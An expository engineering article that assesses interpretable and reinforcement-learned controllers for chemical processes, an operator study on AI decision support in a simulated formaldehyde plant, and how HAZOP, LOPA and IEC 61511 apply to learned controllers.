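Hein and Labisch (2021), in *Trustworthy AI for Process Automation on a Chylla-Haase Polymerization Reactor*, applied the same method to a standard reactor problem. The reactor was a simulation built into Siemens's own control system. An ordinary PID loop controlled the temperature, and the learned formula moved that loop's setpoint. The researchers recorded 100 simulated batches with one setpoint change in each, trained a neural network to predict the reactor, and ran 100 rounds of genetic programming with 500 formulas per round. They then chose a formula with process experts, since longer ones scored hardly any better. Converted from scaled variables to kelvin, it is:

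PID setpoint = S + (S − T) − (T − T₃₀) − 6.47

S is the temperature the operator wants, T is the present temperature and T₃₀ is the temperature 30 seconds ago. A control engineer will recognise the parts. The first bracket corrects the present error, the second slows the reactor if it has been warming, and the last term is a constant. The software keeps the result between 352 and 365 K.

Suppose the target is 358 K and the reactor is at 356 K, having warmed by 3 K in the last 30 seconds. The formula gives 358 + 2 − 3 − 6.47, or 350.5 K, which the software raises to 352 K. The controller starts cooling while the reactor is still 2 K too cold. This makes sense when the reaction is about to supply more heat, though an operator might object to it. Because the arithmetic gives the whole reason for the move, an attribution tool could not improve the explanation.

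The formula's constant puts the PID loop's setpoint 6.47 K below the operator's target even when the reactor is steady and exactly on target. This probably offsets the reaction heat that made the original controller overshoot. But a PID loop with integral action eventually brings the temperature to its setpoint, and under this formula the two are equal only when the reactor is 3.2 K below the operator's target. A less reactive batch that ran long enough to settle would therefore stay about 3 K too cold, which allows monomer to accumulate in a semi-batch reactor. The simulated batches lasted only 10 to 40 minutes and may never have settled.

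An engineer can read the 6.47 directly from the formula, but can work out the 3.2 K only by considering the formula together with the loop underneath it. This limit applies to readable controllers in general, since even a complete description of the controller does not show how the plant will respond.

In the simulation, the formula reduced the deviation from the target by 33.5% at 358 K, 37.7% at 362 K and 30.1% at 365 K, compared with the original PID loop with a constant setpoint. At 352 K the reduction was only 0.3%, because the setpoint could not go any lower. Hein and Labisch did not test a neural policy on the reactor, so the study doesn't show whether one would have performed better, or by how much. They also didn't retune the PID loop, which might have removed some of the overshoot more simply.

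A short formula can also contain an outright hazard. For a real cart and pole, built from inexpensive parts, Hein and colleagues found a formula that includes this term:

− (earlier angle) / (0.65 + earlier angular speed)

If the earlier angle was 0.05 and the speed −0.64, the term is −5. At a speed of −0.66 it is +5, and in between it can be arbitrarily large. The controller balanced the pole, so the speed may seldom have come near −0.65. On a reactor, an engineer would reject the formula or add a limit. Anyone who knows not to divide by zero can quickly find this fault in a readable formula, whereas a neural network with a similarly abrupt response could pass many tests before anyone noticed.

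### PID gains that change during the run

A single formula may be too simple for a reactor that behaves differently at different temperatures. Engineers often use different PID gains in different operating regions of such reactors. In *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) let a small neural network choose the gains continuously.

The simulated reactor turns substance A into the product B, and B into an unwanted substance C. One PID loop controls the concentration of B through the coolant temperature, and another controls the volume through the inflow. Every 12.5 seconds, the network receives recent measurements and setpoints and returns the three settings of each loop, within fixed bounds. The PID formula then calculates how much to change each input rather than its new value, so a sudden change of gain doesn't jolt the plant.

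An engineer can log the gains, compare them with familiar values and see which PID term moved the coolant, but cannot see why the network changed a gain. The readable part is therefore one level lower than in a recipe, at the individual coolant moves.

On a test that included a setpoint outside the training range, the combined controller scored −1.33, where zero is perfect. A PID controller with fixed gains scored −1.77, and a neural network without the PID layer scored −2.08. Bloor and colleagues call the benefit over fixed gains marginal. The PID layer also helped when the feed became richer and the change was not measured. The combined controller scored −1.38 in that test, and the plain network scored −1.76. A good reason to include PID is that it reacts to the error whatever the cause.

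The most instructive test pushed the concentration of B close to its maximum. Raising the reactor temperature increases the concentration of B up to a peak, beyond which the concentration falls because the second reaction consumes B faster than the first makes it. A PID loop with a positive gain raises the temperature when there is too little B. Past the peak, this lowers the concentration further, so the loop raises the temperature again.

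Both PID-based controllers became unstable there. The fixed one scored −6.81 and the one with learned gains scored −4.04. The bounds allowed gains from −5 to 25, so the network could have output a lower or even negative gain, but its training had not covered the peak and it kept the gain high. After Bloor and colleagues added the peak to the training, the network lowered the gain and the score improved to −2.07.

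An engineer who read the gain during the failure would probably have found nothing wrong with it, since similar values had worked at lower concentrations. The controller failed because the reactor's response had changed sign. A step test on the simulator near the peak would have revealed this, just as engineers check the signs in an MPC gain matrix. The check is urgent on a strongly exothermic reactor, because a controller that keeps raising the temperature also moves the reactor towards runaway.

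### Starting from a model predictive controller

MPC can also supply the readable part. For a linear model, engineers can solve the optimisation problem in advance for every possible state. The solution divides the states into regions according to which limits are active, and within each region the best action is a linear formula. For the heated tank, a controller of this kind might be:

- below 60 °C, open the steam valve fully
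- from 60 to 80 °C, set the valve to 50 − 5 × (temperature − 70) per cent
- above 80 °C, close the valve

Braniff and Tian build a neural network, called a Y-wise affine neural network (YANN), that reproduces such a set of formulas exactly. They then add extra layers whose paired positive and negative weights initially cancel out, so before training the network behaves exactly like the linear MPC. Training on the full nonlinear process gradually changes the extra layers, without the random exploration that ordinary reinforcement learning needs.

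On the reactor with the 480 K limit, the starting controller had seven regions. It never exceeded the limit in 50 training runs, while an ordinary algorithm exceeded it once in one trial and nine times in another. In tests after training, its average cost was 92, compared with 664 and 604 for the ordinary controllers.

Nearly all of this came from the starting point, however. The YANN controller's average cost was already 94 before any training. Training improved it by 2% overall and made it slightly worse in four of the ten test runs. Braniff and Tian accordingly describe the expectation of steady improvement as heuristic confidence, not a guarantee. For this reactor, engineers could skip the training and keep the seven linear formulas, giving up the 2% improvement for a controller they can read completely.

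*Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks* (Braniff and Tian, 2026) makes a broader comparison, using three simulated processes from the PC-Gym library. The table shows the total cost. Lower is better, and figures are comparable only within a row.

| Process | Nonlinear MPC | YANN controller | Best ordinary reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stirred tank reactor | 1.77 | 1.79 | 4.40 |
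| Four tanks | 588 | 1,075 | 1,025 |
| Extraction column | 43.1 | 57.1 | 2,148 |

The ordinary methods did much worse than the YANN controller on the reactor and the column, despite having four times as many training runs. On the four tanks, with equal training, the best of them had a slightly lower cost than the YANN controller but more than ten times its steady-state error. All the ordinary methods were also prone to fail in training from certain starting levels because they drove the tanks to impossible operating points, which the YANN controller never did.

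The paper concludes that the YANN controller approaches the performance of nonlinear MPC without needing a full nonlinear model. This is true of the reactor, but on the four tanks its control cost was 83% higher than that of nonlinear MPC. The published tables also leave out the control cost before training, so they can't show how much of the result comes from the readable starting formulas and how much from the layers that training changed.

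After training, each region has a linear formula plus a small neural network. On the reactor with the 480 K limit, the policy had 3,416 adjustable parameters, which nobody can read. An engineer can still calculate the original formula's action at any moment and subtract it from the actual one. If the formula gives a valve opening of 40% and the controller sets 43%, training accounts for 3 percentage points. A plant could display this difference and cap it at, say, 5 points. Only decisions with large differences would then need a post-hoc explanation, and engineers could look for the states where they occur.

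### Strategies that the form rules out

Nonlinear MPC produced the shortest batches in Brandner and Lucia's tests. Part of the recipe controllers' extra batch time may come from imperfect training. The rest comes from the recipe, which allows only one temperature setpoint per phase. Towards the end of a batch, little monomer remains and the reaction releases less heat. A controller free to vary the setpoint could then warm the reactor gradually to finish sooner, but a recipe controller has to hold one temperature until 99% of the monomer has reacted.

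*Recipe-Free Synthesis of Optimal Operation Trajectories for Batch Processes* makes this objection to recipes in general. A recipe keeps a batch safe because it includes the constraints indirectly, but its structure may also exclude more efficient ways to run the process. The study states these constraints explicitly and optimises simulated batches without a recipe. In one case with several objectives, the result strongly outperformed a recipe-based benchmark.

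The three phases of the Dortmund recipe were inspired by how an optimising controller had run the same reactor, an advantage many plants would lack. Engineers who start from a recipe written decades ago might keep a poor strategy and tune it very well. The 14 numbers would be just as readable, but the engineers could not tell from them that a different order of steps could save another hour.

Engineers can measure this loss if they have a model good enough for offline optimisation, even one too slow to run during a batch. They could compare the recipe with the optimised run, add a phase where the two differ most, and train again. A second holding temperature at the end of the batch would add perhaps four numbers to read and certify: a setpoint, two gains and a switching condition. If it saved ten minutes, most plants would accept the extra complexity. Once further phases save only seconds,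 engineers lose very little by keeping that reactor's controller readable, at least in simulation.

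## A control-room experiment with 47 participants

An operator facing an alarm may have a few minutes to decide whether to follow a recommendation, much less than the day an engineer can spend studying a recipe or formula before approving it. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) studied such decisions in a simulated chemical plant. One group of participants had an AI system that recommended actions, and the other did not. Some of the recommended values came from reinforcement learning, so participants with the system had to decide whether to act on the output of a learned policy.

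### Three faults in a formaldehyde plant

The simulated plant makes 10,000 kg per hour of formaldehyde solution from methanol and air. It has 80 alarms, some of them irrelevant on purpose. Participants dealt with three faults, always in the same order:

- The automatic control of nitrogen flow into the methanol tank fails. The pump keeps drawing methanol out, so the tank pressure falls until the operator sets the flow by hand.
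- The nitrogen supply itself fails. The operator has to switch to a backup that takes two minutes to start, and slow the pump in the meantime.
- A temperature controller in the heat-recovery section fails, and adjusting the cooling water by hand doesn't help. The operator has to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating while someone makes the repair on site.

Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering. On average they rated their familiarity with the industry at 3 out of 5 and with control rooms at 2. They had 30 to 45 minutes of training, and each scenario lasted 15 to 18 minutes. Abbas and colleagues report 47 participants in total, but their group sizes, 23 without AI and 25 with it, add up to 48. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) reports the same experiment with 48 participants.

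Both groups had the full written procedures on screen, arranged by alarm, with steps for troubleshooting, control and evaluation. The AI group also had a suggestion box that showed the fault, its possible consequences and a shortened procedure with values to enter. Whenever the suggestion changed, a button blinked and participants had to click it to acknowledge the change.

### Where the recommended value came from

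An influence diagram, which the researchers built from the plant's physical equations, found the fault and chose the action. It is a network of variables linked by probabilities, with decisions and costs added. To detect a fault, it checks whether the present readings belong together:

conflict = log [ P(e₁) × P(e₂) × … / P(e₁, e₂, …) ]

Here e₁, e₂ and so on are the readings. The top of the fraction is how often they would coincide if they were unrelated, and the bottom is how often they actually do. Suppose automatic mode is on 95% of the time, nitrogen flow is low 5% of the time, and the two coincide 0.1% of the time. The conflict is log(0.0475 / 0.001), or 3.9. Any value above zero suggests something is wrong. The software then adds a possible fault to the readings. If the flow controller fails 0.1% of the time, and 95% of the coincidences involve that failure, the conflict drops to −3.0,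 so the failure explains the readings.

The diagram then compares actions by their expected utility:

EU(action) = Σ U(action, outcome) × P(outcome | readings)

If one flow setting leaves a 10% chance of an accident costing $1 million and another leaves a 0.1% chance, their expected costs are $100,000 and $1,000. The diagram covers the next ten minutes in one-minute steps. It uses ranges instead of exact values because finer divisions would make its probability tables too large to compute in time.

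Reinforcement learning supplies the exact value. Each fault has its own policy, trained on the simulator with a reward that fell as process variables moved away from their setpoints. In the first scenario, the diagram recommended a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 m³/h, and the policy chose 5.6. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2023) explain in *Dynamic Influence Diagram-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework and Application for Decision Support* that operators see the policy's value if it lies within the diagram's range, and the range itself otherwise.

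This is a sensible safeguard, but it means the reason on the screen didn't come from the policy. "The flow controller has failed" explains why someone has to set the flow by hand, but not why the policy chose 5.6 instead of 4.5. The message would be the same if the policy had picked a number in that range at random.

### Faster action, much the same outcomes

The AI system's clearest effect was on speed. Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared 21 people from each group. Reaction time is the time to the first required step, such as switching a valve to manual, and response time is the time to the main corrective action. The times appear to be in seconds. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the AI system had no effect.

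| | Without AI | With AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction, scenario 1 | 276 | 107 | below 0.01 |
| Reaction, scenario 2 | 267 | 63 | below 0.01 |
| Reaction, scenario 3 | 190 | 117 | 0.14 |
| Response, scenario 1 | 339 | 259 | 0.07 |
| Response, scenario 2 | 361 | 155 | below 0.01 |
| Response, scenario 3 | 788 | 680 | 0.08 |

The differences in reaction time are about 1.7, 2.5 and 0.8 standard deviations, and the first two are very large for an experiment with people. They are also easy to explain, because the suggestion box could identify a fault before any alarm sounded and its shortened procedure left out the troubleshooting steps. A plain message such as "switch the nitrogen valve to manual" might have saved as much time.

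Abbas and colleagues found that the AI group did better on "overall performance", which ranks people by how quickly they recovered. But the consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups.

In the third and hardest scenario, the AI group showed no significant advantage in time or overall performance. Its accuracy was lower and its reported workload higher than with the easier faults. The supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them managed to ignore the other alarms, as Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*.

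Abbas and colleagues suggest letting the software take over in such moments, with the operator's consent. They trained a statistical model on the plant and interface logs to recognise when someone was about to fail, and report 95.8% accuracy for the third scenario. But they identified the model's "failure" state by comparing it with the known outcomes, and they don't give a separate accuracy for people whose data wasn't used in training.

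### Little evidence of a lighter workload

In the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), people rate mental, physical and time demands, their own performance, effort and frustration. Abbas and colleagues say the AI system reduced workload, but in the tests by Mietkiewicz and colleagues, the overall index did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.59). Only frustration was significantly lower with AI (p = 0.04 or 0.02, depending on the test). With six ratings compared, one such result could well be due to chance.

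Physiological measurements are slightly more favourable. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, reanalysed 41 of the participants, adjusting for each person's baseline where the data allowed. Pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly between the groups. The AI group had smaller pupils (F = 9.41, p = 0.003), which often indicates less mental effort.

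That p-value is probably too low. The analysis has 91 observations from at most 41 people, so it seems to treat each person's scenarios as if they came from different people. Pupil size may also have differed because the two groups were looking at different parts of the screen, and pupils shrink in brighter light. The eye-tracking maps show that the AI group looked more at the suggestion box than at the procedures. Their gaze also rested longer on each point and moved in shorter, slower jumps. Abbas and colleagues interpret this as more focused and deliberate thinking, but reading a short text in one place would produce much the same eye movements.

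### Did situation awareness rise or fall?

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in the plant, why, and what will happen next. Abbas and colleagues report in their abstract and conclusion that it increased with the AI system. But in their results and discussion they describe it as lower, and in their introduction they warn that it may fall and that operators may rely too heavily on the system. They measured it in two ways, which have to be considered separately.

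The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is a questionnaire that people fill in about themselves after each scenario. Mietkiewicz and colleagues tested its ten ratings one by one and found no significant difference on any of them. Abbas and colleagues plot a lower combined score for the AI group, but it is unclear what a lower score means. The standard formula is:

SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

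Demand is how unstable and complex the situation seems, and supply is how much attention the person has available. Abbas and colleagues instead print "demand − supply", which moves in the opposite direction. For example, someone who scores 15 for understanding, 12 for demand and 20 for supply has a standard score of 23, but the printed formula gives −8. If the situation then seems calmer and demand drops to 9, the standard score rises to 26 while the other falls to −11. If the researchers used the formula as printed, the AI group's lower score could be an improvement. This might also explain why the article reports both results.

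In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), participants answer questions while they work. On this measure, the AI group scored significantly lower overall and on two of the three parts, monitoring and intervention. The warning in the introduction is based on this result.

The experiment also has weaknesses. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the questions as part of a wider study of 92 people, which also tested paper procedures. Researchers scored the answers from 1 to 5 and presumably knew which group each person was in. The groups also answered differently worded questions. People without AI had to say which of two alarms needed checking first and why, while people with AI had to say what the decision support system was about. Someone who understood the tank well could still answer the question about the system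 poorly.

The last question avoids this problem because both groups heard the same words. After acting, participants had to answer "what do you think will change in the system?" and explain why. This appears to be the part labelled "intervention", on which the AI group scored significantly lower. That is reasonable, though not strong, evidence that people who followed the suggestions were worse at predicting the effects of their actions.

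That would make sense, since the suggestion box showed the fault and the action but apparently no forecast of the result. The influence diagram already predicts ten minutes ahead, and Mietkiewicz and colleagues propose a "What If" display showing the consequences of each choice. A line like "tank pressure should be back to normal in four minutes" might recover some of the lost awareness with very little extra work.

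The claim of better awareness has some support only within the AI group. People who acknowledged more suggestions, or stayed closer to the recommended values, tended to have higher SPAM scores. But two of the group's three questions were about the suggestions, so anyone who had read them carefully had an advantage.

The experiment can't show over-reliance, which means following a system when it is wrong, because the researchers treated the AI's recommendations as optimal throughout. They did see some under-reliance. In *Lessons Learnt*, Amazu and colleagues report that many people in the AI group preferred the ordinary procedures and turned to the AI only when they were short of time. Some tried to follow both, thought that the two contradicted each other, and gave up on the AI. Others missed its suggestions or skipped steps.

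### Trust, and six people compared

Only the AI group answered questions about trust, and only after all three scenarios. Those who reported more trust tended to react faster and have a lower pulse. People who rated the system as easier to understand also tended to have higher SPAM scores, which is the experiment's closest result to a finding about explanation. Neither finding shows what caused what, because someone who handled the faults well would probably come away both calmer and more trusting. Abbas and colleagues also highlight every correlation above 0.4. With 25 people, two unrelated measures will show a correlation that strong, positive or negative, about one time in 20, and the researchers compared dozens of measures.

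Abbas and colleagues chose six members of the AI group and compared them in pairs to see how people used the support. The "short procedure" is the procedure in the suggestion box, and the "learned value" is the number from reinforcement learning.

| Person | Relied on | Industry familiarity (1–5) | Compared with the other in the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| P21 | Short procedure | 1 | Faster recovery, more accurate |
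| P24 | Short procedure and learned value | 3 | Better awareness, higher workload, worse consequences |
| P30 | Full procedures | 4 | Slower, more alarms, worse consequences |
| P32 | Short procedure and learned value | 3 | Faster, better awareness, found the AI extra work |
| P37 | Short and full procedures | 3 | Slower, more alarms, worse consequences |
| P96 | Short procedure and learned value | 3 | More accurate, better awareness, found the AI extra work |

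The last two pairs suggest it helps to follow the AI closely. In the first pair, however, the person who paid little attention to the learned value did better than the one who used it, so even these hand-picked cases don't show that reinforcement learning added anything to the diagram's range. P30, who ignored the AI and failed, gave it a higher trust score than P32 did. Abbas and colleagues suggest that P30 thought following it would have gone better. If that is right, a trust questionnaire is a poor guide to whether people will use a system.

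Participants with more industry experience also tended to prefer the full procedures. Working operators have far more experience than these students, so they might use the suggestion box less.

### What operators want to know

The sessions showed that participants needed a forecast of what their actions would do and how long the effects would take. *Lessons Learnt* describes participants who were unsure what their actions would do, decided that nothing was working, and switched to other steps that were sometimes wrong. The procedures didn't always give a waiting time after an action, and people under time pressure were tempted to intervene again at once. Participants also asked for a message confirming that the task was done.

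Research with professional operators is still at an early stage. *Human-centered Explainable-AI* describes tests of a prototype with control-room operators at a copper mine and a paper manufacturer, but the AI analysed process data and did not control anything. Hashmati and colleagues (2024) designed explanation screens with expert process operators because they believed designers first need to closely understand how operators make decisions. They knew of no earlier research on tailoring the feedback operators give an AI system to the needs of particular experts.

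The largest effort was probably EXPLAIN, a European project led by the automation company ABB from 2022 to 2025, with the mining company Boliden and the forestry group Södra among its partners. ITEA, the research programme behind it, says the project began with almost no examples from the process industries and involved operators from the start. The project's guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, covers how to design explanations and collect feedback. Designers can learn from this work what operators ask for, but they need an experiment to find out whether those explanations lead to better decisions about a learned controller.

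### A test that would isolate the explanation

The two groups in the formaldehyde experiment differed in too many ways at once. The AI group had earlier warnings, a diagnosis, fewer steps and an exact value. To find out what an explanation adds, every group should receive the same recommendation at the same moment, and only the text beside it should differ. For "set nitrogen flow to 5.6 m³/h", the versions might be:

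| Condition | Text beside the recommendation |
|---|---|
| No explanation | None |
| Generic attribution | "Input 4: +0.31. Input 2: −0.08." |
| Domain-aware explanation | "Tank pressure is 98,000 Pa and falling. At 5.6 m³/h it should return to 101,200 Pa in about four minutes." |

The domain-aware text would have to come from tests of the policy itself, not from general knowledge of the tank.

Every group should also occasionally receive a deliberately wrong recommendation, such as 0.6 m³/h while the pressure is falling. There are at least two ways to produce one, and explanations could have opposite effects in the two cases. If the policy is faulty, a faithful explanation such as "flow reduced because pressure is low" should expose the error. If the pressure transmitter is stuck at a high reading, "flow reduced because pressure is high" would match the reading on the screen and could make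 the wrong action more convincing.

Experiments in other fields offer models for this. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review, found that participants responded to proposals from automation in six of its studies (35%). In one of them, people checked drone mission plans for broken constraints. The equivalent in a plant would be a recommendation that breaks an operating constraint.

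*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* shows why agreement alone is a poor measure. It cites a system in Catalonia that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Staff agree with the system 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its predictions that a prisoner will reoffend are correct. The study tested whether changing when people see the advice reduces this compliance. In a control room, half the operators could give their own diagnosis before the recommendation appears.

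The main result should therefore be two numbers, the share of correct recommendations that operators accept and the share of wrong ones they accept. Suppose one group accepts 95% of the correct ones and 70% of the wrong ones, and another accepts 90% and 25%. If 100 out of 2,000 recommendations are wrong, the first group makes 165 mistakes (95 correct recommendations rejected and 70 wrong ones accepted) and the second makes 215 (190 and 25). The first group has better total accuracy, but it carries out 70 wrong actions compared with 25. For a reactor that can overheat, most plant managers would prefer the second group.

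The researchers should also ask every participant the same forecasting question, such as what the tank pressure will be in five minutes, and score the answers against the simulator. This would measure awareness without anyone having to judge the answers. Workload, trust and decision time are also worth recording, mainly to find out whether better decisions take operators more time or effort.

The main practical obstacle is recruiting enough participants. If each person saw one wrong recommendation, and a better explanation cut acceptance of it from 70% to 45%, the researchers would need nearly 60 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few plants could spare that many operators. A more realistic design would show each operator every type of explanation on different faults, in varying order, over several sessions. It would also keep wrong recommendations rare enough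 that operators don't start to suspect every recommendation.

Facilities suitable for this kind of experiment already exist. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes a similar evaluation for electricity grids, in a replica control room with 16 operator consoles and with participants who have substantial expertise in grid operation. A plant running a learned controller in advisory mode could collect some of the same information by logging which recommendations its operators refuse and why. It could not safely introduce deliberately wrong recommendations, so testing operators' responses to those has to stay in a simulator.

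## Process-safety reviews and AI rules applied to a learned controller

A plant that handles flammable or toxic materials can't rely on operators to notice every wrong valve movement in time. In safety reviews, engineers therefore assume that the controls will sometimes fail and work out what would happen next. These reviews are decades older than learned controllers but need little change to cover them. Explaining the controller's policy helps with only some of the review steps.

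For example, a learned controller might hold the liquid level at the bottom of a distillation column by moving an outlet valve. During start-up, 12 m³ of liquid an hour flows into the bottom of the column, which has a cross-section of 3 m², so if the valve closes, the level rises by 1 m every 15 minutes. The normal level is 1 m. An alarm sounds at 1.5 m, and an interlock stops the feed at 2.5 m. At 3 m, liquid covers the pipe that returns vapour from the reboiler.

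### One row of a hazard study

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured team review of a process. *Incorporating Resilience into HAZOP to Enhance Process Safety in Industrial Facilities* (Almousa, Hoseyni and Cordiner, 2025) traces the method to the British chemical company ICI in the late 1960s. The team divides the plant into sections called nodes and combines guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" with quantities such as flow, level and pressure to form deviations, such as "no flow". For each deviation, the team lists possible causes, consequences and existing safeguards, rates the risk and recommends action.

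One row for the learned controller might be:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Node | Bottom of the column and its outlet line |
| Deviation | More level |
| Cause | The policy holds the outlet valve closed at an inflow of 12 m³/h, because its training covered only 20 to 40 m³/h |
| Consequence | Liquid covers the vapour return after 30 minutes, may damage the trays, and can eventually leave through the top of the column and catch fire |
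| Safeguards | Alarm at 1.5 m, with a procedure for opening the valve by hand; interlock at 2.5 m with its own level transmitter |
| Action | Switch to a PID loop when inflow is outside 20 to 40 m³/h; simulate the policy from 0 to 20 m³/h; confirm that the interlock stays active during start-up |

The consequence is realistic, as the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery showed. Operators there overfilled a column during start-up while its outlet valve was closed, and the explosion killed 15 people. The team would also check how much liquid is still on the trays when the interlock stops the feed, since there is room for only 1.5 m³ between the 2.5 m and 3 m levels.

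Almousa and colleagues rate risk by multiplying severity by likelihood, each on a scale from 1 to 5. A major consequence (4) that the team considers possible (3) scores 12, a high risk. If the team considers it unlikely (2), the score drops to 8, a moderate risk.

### Finding causes with the help of explanations

For an ordinary level loop, the team would list causes such as a stuck valve, a failed transmitter or a wrong setpoint. "The policy fails" is too vague to add to that list, because nobody could use it to choose a safeguard or a test. An input sweep like the one used on the compressors can show the specific conditions under which the policy fails. Suppose engineers hold the level reading at 1.3 m, lower the inflow reading from 40 to 0 m³/h, and find that the valve closes below 18 m³/h. The team can then write the row above.

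The sweep also suggests another cause, a failed inflow meter. If the meter reads zero while the column is running normally, the policy will close the outlet while liquid is still flowing in. A PID loop that reads only the level can't fail in this way. For a policy with ten inputs, the team has to consider the failure of ten instruments. Attributions can help the team rank these failures, as with the compressors, but the team shouldn't use them to decide which to leave out, because an input with almost no influence in normal operation may matter a great deal during an upset.

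Almousa and colleagues note that traditional studies avoid complications such as multiple failures. This is a bigger weakness with a learned controller, which might respond badly to a combination of conditions that are each ordinary, such as a low inflow and a hot feed. Engineers can search for such combinations on a simulator. Ten inputs with three values each give 59,049 cases, which would take about 16 hours to run at one second per case.

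A plausible explanation can also mislead the team. "The outlet is closed because inflow is low and the column must not run dry" is a good reason when the level is 0.3 m, but not when it is 1.3 m. Someone who accepted it at the higher level might change the likelihood from possible to unlikely, which would lower the risk rating from high to moderate without any change to the plant.

In the United States, plants with large amounts of hazardous chemicals must do a HAZOP or an equivalent analysis. eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119) requires a team with expertise in engineering and operations, including someone with experience of the particular process and someone who knows the analysis method. Nobody on the team has to understand reinforcement learning, so a plant would be wise to add the person who trained the policy.

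### Layers of protection

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) puts approximate numbers on one row of the study. Suppose the level control fails in a way that fills the column 0.1 times a year, the operator fails to respond to the alarm in 0.1 of those cases, and the interlock fails in 0.01 of the cases that remain. Then:

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

The column would overfill once in 10,000 years on average. The company compares this frequency with the highest it will accept for such an accident and adds protection if the estimate exceeds that limit.

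The figures apply to one cause at a time. The operator has 15 minutes between the alarm and the interlock at the start-up inflow of 12 m³/h, but would have only six at a normal inflow of 30 m³/h. In that case, the team might give the alarm no credit.

Multiplying the figures is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose the policy and the alarm both use the same level transmitter, which sticks at a low reading 0.02 times a year. The policy then keeps the outlet closed and the alarm stays silent, so these failures contribute 0.02 × 1 × 0.01, or 0.0002 overfills a year. The other 0.08 failures a year add 0.00008, and the total nearly triples to 0.00028. If the interlock used that transmitter too, the column would overfill about once in 50 years.

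### Why a plausible explanation doesn't change the sum

The control-failure rate of 0.1 a year usually comes from experience with ordinary control loops. Nobody has comparable experience with learned controllers. ENEOS Materials reports more than four years of routine operation without a problem caused by its model, but even four years without any failure would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 0.75 failures a year. Supporting a rate of 0.1 at the same confidence would take about 30 failure-free years. A cautious team might assume one failure a year, which raises the frequency of overfilling to 0.001 a year.

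IEC 61511, the international standard for safety functions in process plants, also limits how low a figure the team may use. Unless ordinary controls themselves meet the standard, the plant can't assume that they fail dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours. That is about 0.09 times a year, so the 0.1 in the sum is already close to the lowest figure the plant could claim.

Explanations can still make failures rarer if engineers use them to find and correct a fault, such as the closed valve at low inflow. The corrected policy's test results would be the evidence of improvement. An explanation that only sounds right is not evidence of this, and even a faithful one describes what the policy does without showing how often situations it handles badly will occur.

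An explanation could raise or lower the operator's failure probability. A good forecast on the screen might help the operator act sooner, but an explanation based on a stuck transmitter might delay them. If it led operators to wait too long in a third of the cases where they would otherwise have acted in time, their failure probability would rise from 0.1 to 0.4, and the column would overfill four times as often.

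For the interlock, the average probability of failure is roughly:

½ × rate of hidden failures × time between tests

With one hidden failure every 50 years and a test every year, this gives ½ × 0.02 × 1, or 0.01. Testing every two years would double the result to 0.02. The policy does not appear in this formula, which is the main reason for keeping the interlock separate from the policy.

### How much credit ordinary control may claim

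IEC 61511 uses the term "basic process control system" for a plant's ordinary controls. A learned controller that moves an outlet valve is part of that system, whether the policy runs inside the DCS or on a separate computer. In edition 2.1, clause 9.3 covers ordinary control as a protection layer, and clause 9.4 covers preventing failures that share a cause.

The ordinary controls can count as protection against some accidents. For example, if a pump failure made the level rise, the level controller might open the outlet and prevent overfilling. But a plant may claim that this reduces risk by a factor of at most 10, as Kenexis, a process-safety consultancy, explains in its functional safety podcast. In a LOPA, the plant must therefore assume that the controller fails in at least one case in ten. To claim even this reduction for a learned controller, a plant should have test results for the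 upset in question, because that upset may be rare or missing in the training data.

The standard also limits how many layers of ordinary control can count as protection. If a control failure starts the event, the plant may claim only one further layer, which must be independent of the failure. Otherwise it may claim two. This limit matters for learned controllers because they often come with several software safeguards. Suppose an engineer claims a risk reduction factor of 10 for each of three safeguards: a safety layer that corrects the policy's actions, a fallback to PID and an alarm in the DCS. With the interlock, the calculated frequency is 0.000001 a year. Under the standard, only one of the three can count, so the frequency is 0.0001 a year, a hundred times higher.

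Even that one layer has to be independent of the failure. Many DCSs have a standby processor that takes over if the main one fails, but Kenexis warns that this "hot standby" is not the kind of redundancy needed here. The standby would run the same policy on the same readings and close the same valve.

Safety functions like the interlock must be separate enough from ordinary control that a control failure can't compromise them. The safest arrangement gives the interlock its own transmitter, logic and means of stopping the feed. The standard allows some shared equipment if the plant shows by analysis that the risk is acceptable. The ENEOS column kept its existing interlocks, which fits this approach, although the companies haven't published how separate those interlocks are from the control system.

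The US rule requires employers to document that their equipment complies with recognised good engineering practice, and plants commonly use IEC 61511, which is not itself a law, to do so. The standard does not require an explanation of why an ordinary controller moved a valve.

### Retraining as a change to the plant

A hazard study is valid only for the controller that the team reviewed, so the US rule requires a written management-of-change procedure. According to the eCFR text current to August 2026, the rule applies to sites with at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of a highly flammable gas or a flammable liquid in one place, with some exceptions. It also applies to sites with more than a set quantity of a listed chemical, which for formaldehyde is only 1,000 pounds. A US butadiene column could easily hold enough to be covered. The rule would not cover the heated water tank or the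 air compressors.

The procedure must address the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. The plant must also train affected staff before start-up. The only exception is a "replacement in kind", which satisfies the design specification, such as a new transmitter of the same model and settings.

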